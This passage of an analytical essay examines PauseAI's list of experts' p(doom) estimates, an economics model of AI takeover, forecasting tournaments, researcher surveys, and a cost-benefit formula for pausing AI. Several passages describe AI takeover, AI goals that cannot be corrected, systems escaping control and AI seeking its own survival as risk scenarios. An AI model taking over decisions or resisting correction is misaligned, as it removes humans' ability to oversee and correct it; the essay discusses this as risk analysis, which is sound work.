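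Some job titles on PauseAI's list are also out of date. In May 2026 it still described Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission and LeCun as working at Meta, though both had left. A more serious problem is that the list doesn't show that Karnofsky and Leike now work at Anthropic, which matters to readers who want to know what people inside AI companies believe. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* handles this better. It marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI, shows ranges as ranges, and groups people by whether they think external control of AI is enough.

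Pause IA, the sister organisation in France, introduced further errors when it translated the November 2024 version. Its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* presents the list as a ranking of scientists, although it includes Khan, Musk, Shear and Meindertsma. It also mistranslates the note on Meindertsma's entry, so that his remaining 60% of probability becomes 60% of an unnamed group of people who "consider" that we can pause.

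### The list in an economics journal

Growiec and Prettner's article appeared in the journal *Economic Modelling*. They divide the path to doom into four probabilities:

- p1 is the chance that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a given period.
- p2 is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p3 is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing when it does.
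- p4 is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, it cannot correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong, so the total is

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

If all four are 0.5, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this case "Radically Agnostic" and match it to Bengio's 20%. They match Amodei's 10–25% to very different beliefs that also give about 20%, in which transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over. They say the component values are "numerical illustrations only" and that nobody should attribute them to the people named.

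The caveat is necessary because no one can work out four unknowns from a single total. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead calculated a total from its parts, as AI Impacts describes. He estimated the probabilities of six steps leading to an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and multiplied them to get about 5%. He later raised the total to above 10%. Critics can dispute a specific step in Carlsmith's estimate, which they can't do with most entries on PauseAI's list.

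The formula also covers less than PauseAI's definition of doom. In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI that does not take over poses no existential risk, and they acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. PauseAI's definition includes AI-made biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio based his 20% partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, which matches Growiec and Prettner's p1. He also factored in the chance that either AI or people would turn the technology against humanity, which does not fit the formula.

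Their main conclusions do not depend on the table. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it, without trying to predict the true p(doom). They find that even a low risk justifies large spending on safety. Still, the table reproduces PauseAI's editing in the academic literature. It lists Hinton at 50%, omits the 10–20% he gave after considering other people's views, and does not indicate that "Kinda 50-50" was about good outcomes.

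## Whether stated probabilities of doom are evidence

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post two days later, when it had 24.1 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

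Others gave higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, whom PauseAI lists at about 50%, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

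In the Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) wrote that the odds depend on whom one asks, and linked to PauseAI's list.

A stated probability can be evidence of how worried a person is, or of how dangerous AI is. Most of the later criticism concerned its use as evidence of danger, and almost all of it was about p(doom) in general rather than PauseAI's page.

### Numbers without data

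In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts use physics and centuries of records, but nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of this risk "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. In her view, averaging the estimates does not help because it only combines many baseless numbers into one.

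The engineer Jake Gold adds that the public hears "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assumes it is an expert estimate. Yet in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) grants that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs, and thinks it reasonable to warn the public without giving numbers. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% in August 2026 and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

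The usual reply is that the uncertainty remains even if people refuse to give a number. A government still has to decide whether to allow the next large training run, and if it allows the run, it is treating the risk as acceptable. A warning that AI "poses serious risks" also leaves listeners unsure whether the speaker means one chance in ten or one in a million. This is a good reason for people to say what they believe, but it does not make their beliefs accurate, and a government that relies on those beliefs needs some way to check them.

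The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on a large forecasting tournament about existential risk, proposes tracking these forecasts over time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he notes that economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s. But economists can soon check those forecasts against the actual figures. If humanity survives to 2036, that will hardly refute Hubinger's estimate, which could leave almost a 90% chance of that outcome.

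Researchers have therefore looked for smaller events that they can check sooner. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants had to find questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

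In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for measuring the accuracy of experts' predictions, is part of it. The disasters range from those that would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people to those that would kill a tenth of humanity. The forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If the forecasts for the smaller disasters prove accurate, people will have some reason to trust the rest, though accuracy about accidents that kill a thousand people might not carry over to a takeover by superhuman AI.

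Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Because 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo published estimates rather than being independent judgements. The same worry applies to the people on PauseAI's list, many of whom have read and argued with one another for years. If they rely on the same arguments, their estimates are not separate pieces of evidence.

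Human researchers disagree far more. Kauk finds that among 1,321 who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Shendruk takes this kind of spread as a sign that people are making the numbers up. A defender of p(doom) can reply that the spread shows the field has not ruled the danger out. Both can be right, because the spread is weak evidence about the true risk but good evidence against claims that experts have dismissed the danger or agree it is overwhelming.

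### Different events under one name

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King objects that "p(doom)" can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, or that people die soon after someone builds human-level AI. He thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term.

The September estimates are hard to compare because they differ in the periods and assumptions they specify. Hubinger's figure was for ten years. Irving named no period in the statement that Klainerman cites. Williams's figure was for three years and assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The numbers alone would suggest that Williams was seven times as pessimistic as Hubinger, although Hubinger might give a much higher number on Williams's assumption. Even Shendruk, while criticising Hubinger's estimate, changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030",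 which shortens the period by more than half.

People also mean different outcomes by "doom". *Taboo p(doom)* points out that two people could give the same number when one expects AI to kill everyone and the other expects people to live well but slowly lose control of their future. Preventing the first might take very different measures from preventing the second.

This objection is serious for a list of bare percentages, but careful wording can answer most of it. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the probability, by set dates and in two scenarios, of an event in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median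 answers for the slow scenario as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For the rapid scenario they were 1%, 5% and 10%. A reader who saw only one of these figures, without its date and scenario, could easily misjudge what the panel thought.

Yudkowsky, second on PauseAI's list at over 95%, dislikes the term too. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, and then they started trading p(doom) instead. He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. That question would suit PauseAI, which already has a policy to offer, and the answers would reveal more about how people think the danger works. But no policy brings the risk to zero, so anyone who calls a treaty sufficient still has to decide what probability of extinction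 is tolerable.

### Whether the numbers start or stop a discussion

Harford accepts that people need to discuss how to stop AI killing everyone, but he doubts that the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to begin. He argues that predictions often serve as small talk or bids for attention, and that attention to AI can distract people from nuclear war or pandemics. Shendruk has a similar complaint about present harms such as deepfake scams. Harford also describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could not learn from a correct p(doom) whether to guard against engineered viruses or against AI systems that escape control.

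*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that an honest answer to "how likely is it?" is useful to most people, who have never heard the arguments and do not know how worried the field is. The answer lets them find out, and they can then ask why. The paper concedes that people who know the subject have better things to discuss than p(doom).

Something like this happened between Scott Alexander, who is also on PauseAI's list, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) starts from one of Alexander's scenarios and his estimates of between one in five and one in three, then argues against them at great length. Alexander had published reasons that Pinker could dispute. Readers of PauseAI's list have to click on a percentage to look for the reasons, and they may find few if the source is a short remark.

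### What surveys add

Surveys avoid one weakness of the list, because researchers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It worded the extinction question in three ways and gave each version to different respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports means from 14.4% to 19.4% and medians of 5% or 10%. The highest figures came from a version about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than AI causing the outcome in any way. The answers therefore depend partly on what the question brings to mind. PauseAI's 14% matches the mean for the version limited to the next 100 years, the lowest of the three.

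A few high answers can produce these means. If ten researchers answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 90%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%, almost the same as the 5% and 16.2% that AI Impacts found with its most general wording. If the researcher who answered 90% had answered 30% instead, the mean would be 10.3% and the median would still be 5%. Four of the ten answered at least 10%, compared with between 38% and 51% of respondents in the real survey, depending on the wording.

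The median gives a typical researcher's estimate, while the mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be correct. When PauseAI uses the mean in its comparison with a test flight, it asks the passenger to take the engineer who says 90% as seriously as each of the others.

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field. A Harvard audience surveyed in March 2026 leaned pessimistic. They had come to hear Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and the question was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found that the median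 p(doom) among 89 attendees was about 50% before the talk and about 70% an hour later. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

The 2022 tournament involved 169 people. PauseAI ranks the superforecasters' 0.38% on its list, but mentions only in a note that the tournament's domain experts gave 3% for existential risk and 12% for a catastrophe. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because superforecasters have proved themselves only on short-range questions and the domain experts may share the bias that PauseAI acknowledges in safety researchers. Grace and colleagues admit that the researchers they surveyed show signs of forecasting inaccurately, and Shendruk quotes that passage against them.

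| Source | Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Varied | 5–10% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | Domain experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
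| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| Harford, on AIRO | AI systems | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

Most of these estimates are far below those of the best-known people on PauseAI's list, but all except the superforecasters' are still high for a disaster on this scale. Superforecasters nevertheless considered a smaller AI disaster likely. In the institute's 2026 survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

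Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests one reason estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

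Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining basic concepts. But his data cannot show whether learning the concepts makes people worried or being worried leads them to learn the concepts. Only about a tenth of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people with a low p(doom) may still take those risks seriously.

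A substantial p(doom) also doesn't mean that someone thinks about extinction very often. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a British survey asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

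None of AI Impacts' surveys of researchers is very recent. Its 2026 report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but they answered in 2024, before the current generation of AI agents.

### Whether any p(doom) is high enough

Few people would defend gambling with everyone's future, so most readers can accept the appeal at the end of PauseAI's list "however high" their p(doom) is. To go from accepting it to joining PauseAI, a reader also has to believe that even a small risk is unacceptable, that a pause would reduce the risk, and that a pause would do less harm than it prevents.

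Some people on the list evidently stop short of that. Dario Amodei, who gives 10–25%, and Elon Musk, who gives 10–20%, both run companies that build advanced AI. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A person can find the risk unacceptable and still think leaving the work to less careful developers would be worse.

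The case for acting on a low probability is easiest to see in terms of expected lives. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses this to justify more safety research, which costs little. A worldwide pause could cost a great deal more. On this reasoning it is worthwhile if

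p × r × N > C

where p is the chance of extinction without a pause, r is the share of that risk that the pause removes, N is the number of people alive, and C is the number of lives lost because useful AI arrives later.

This calculation assumes that N is 8.2 billion and that a ten-year pause removes a fifth of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If more powerful AI would have prevented 5% of those deaths, the pause leads to 3 million more deaths a year, or 30 million in all. At the researchers' median p(doom) of 5%, the pause saves 82 million lives in expectation and is clearly worthwhile. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves about 6 million, fewer than are lost. The break-even p(doom) is about 1.8%, so on these assumptions PauseAI's "however high" is wrong for anyone whose estimate is lower.

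The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the number of lives lost to the pause rises to 300 million and the break-even point to about 18%. With ranges counted at their midpoints, the estimates of 16 of the 22 individuals on PauseAI's list would still be above that, but the typical AI researcher's would not. If governments could end the pause early once safety research succeeded, fewer lives would be lost. This is part of what Meindertsma means when he says that a pause is reversible and superhuman AI is not.

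Counting future generations pushes the threshold almost to zero, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar objects that weighing 10^58 potential lives makes even a billion deaths today look insignificant, and that the argument can excuse almost anything. He also fears the policing that a worldwide moratorium would require. That harm belongs in C as well, though it is hard to express in lives.

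The value of r is even harder to settle. The institute's panel gave catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. This is some of the best available support for PauseAI's belief that slowing down would help. But the forecasters compared a world where progress happens to be slow with one where it is fast, and did not judge whether a treaty would hold. If a pause drove development into secret or less careful projects, r could be negative. If r were negative, no p(doom) would justify the pause, and a higher p(doom) would strengthen the case against it.

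PauseAI's list helps only with p. It shows that many well-informed people put the danger well above 1.8%, although the weaknesses of the individual entries still apply. It has almost nothing on r beyond the note beside Meindertsma's own estimate, and nothing on C. Asking researchers directly what they want done would give PauseAI better evidence, since they can weigh the drawbacks of delay as well as the danger when they answer. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of that majority may want only a slower pace, which is much less than PauseAI asks for.
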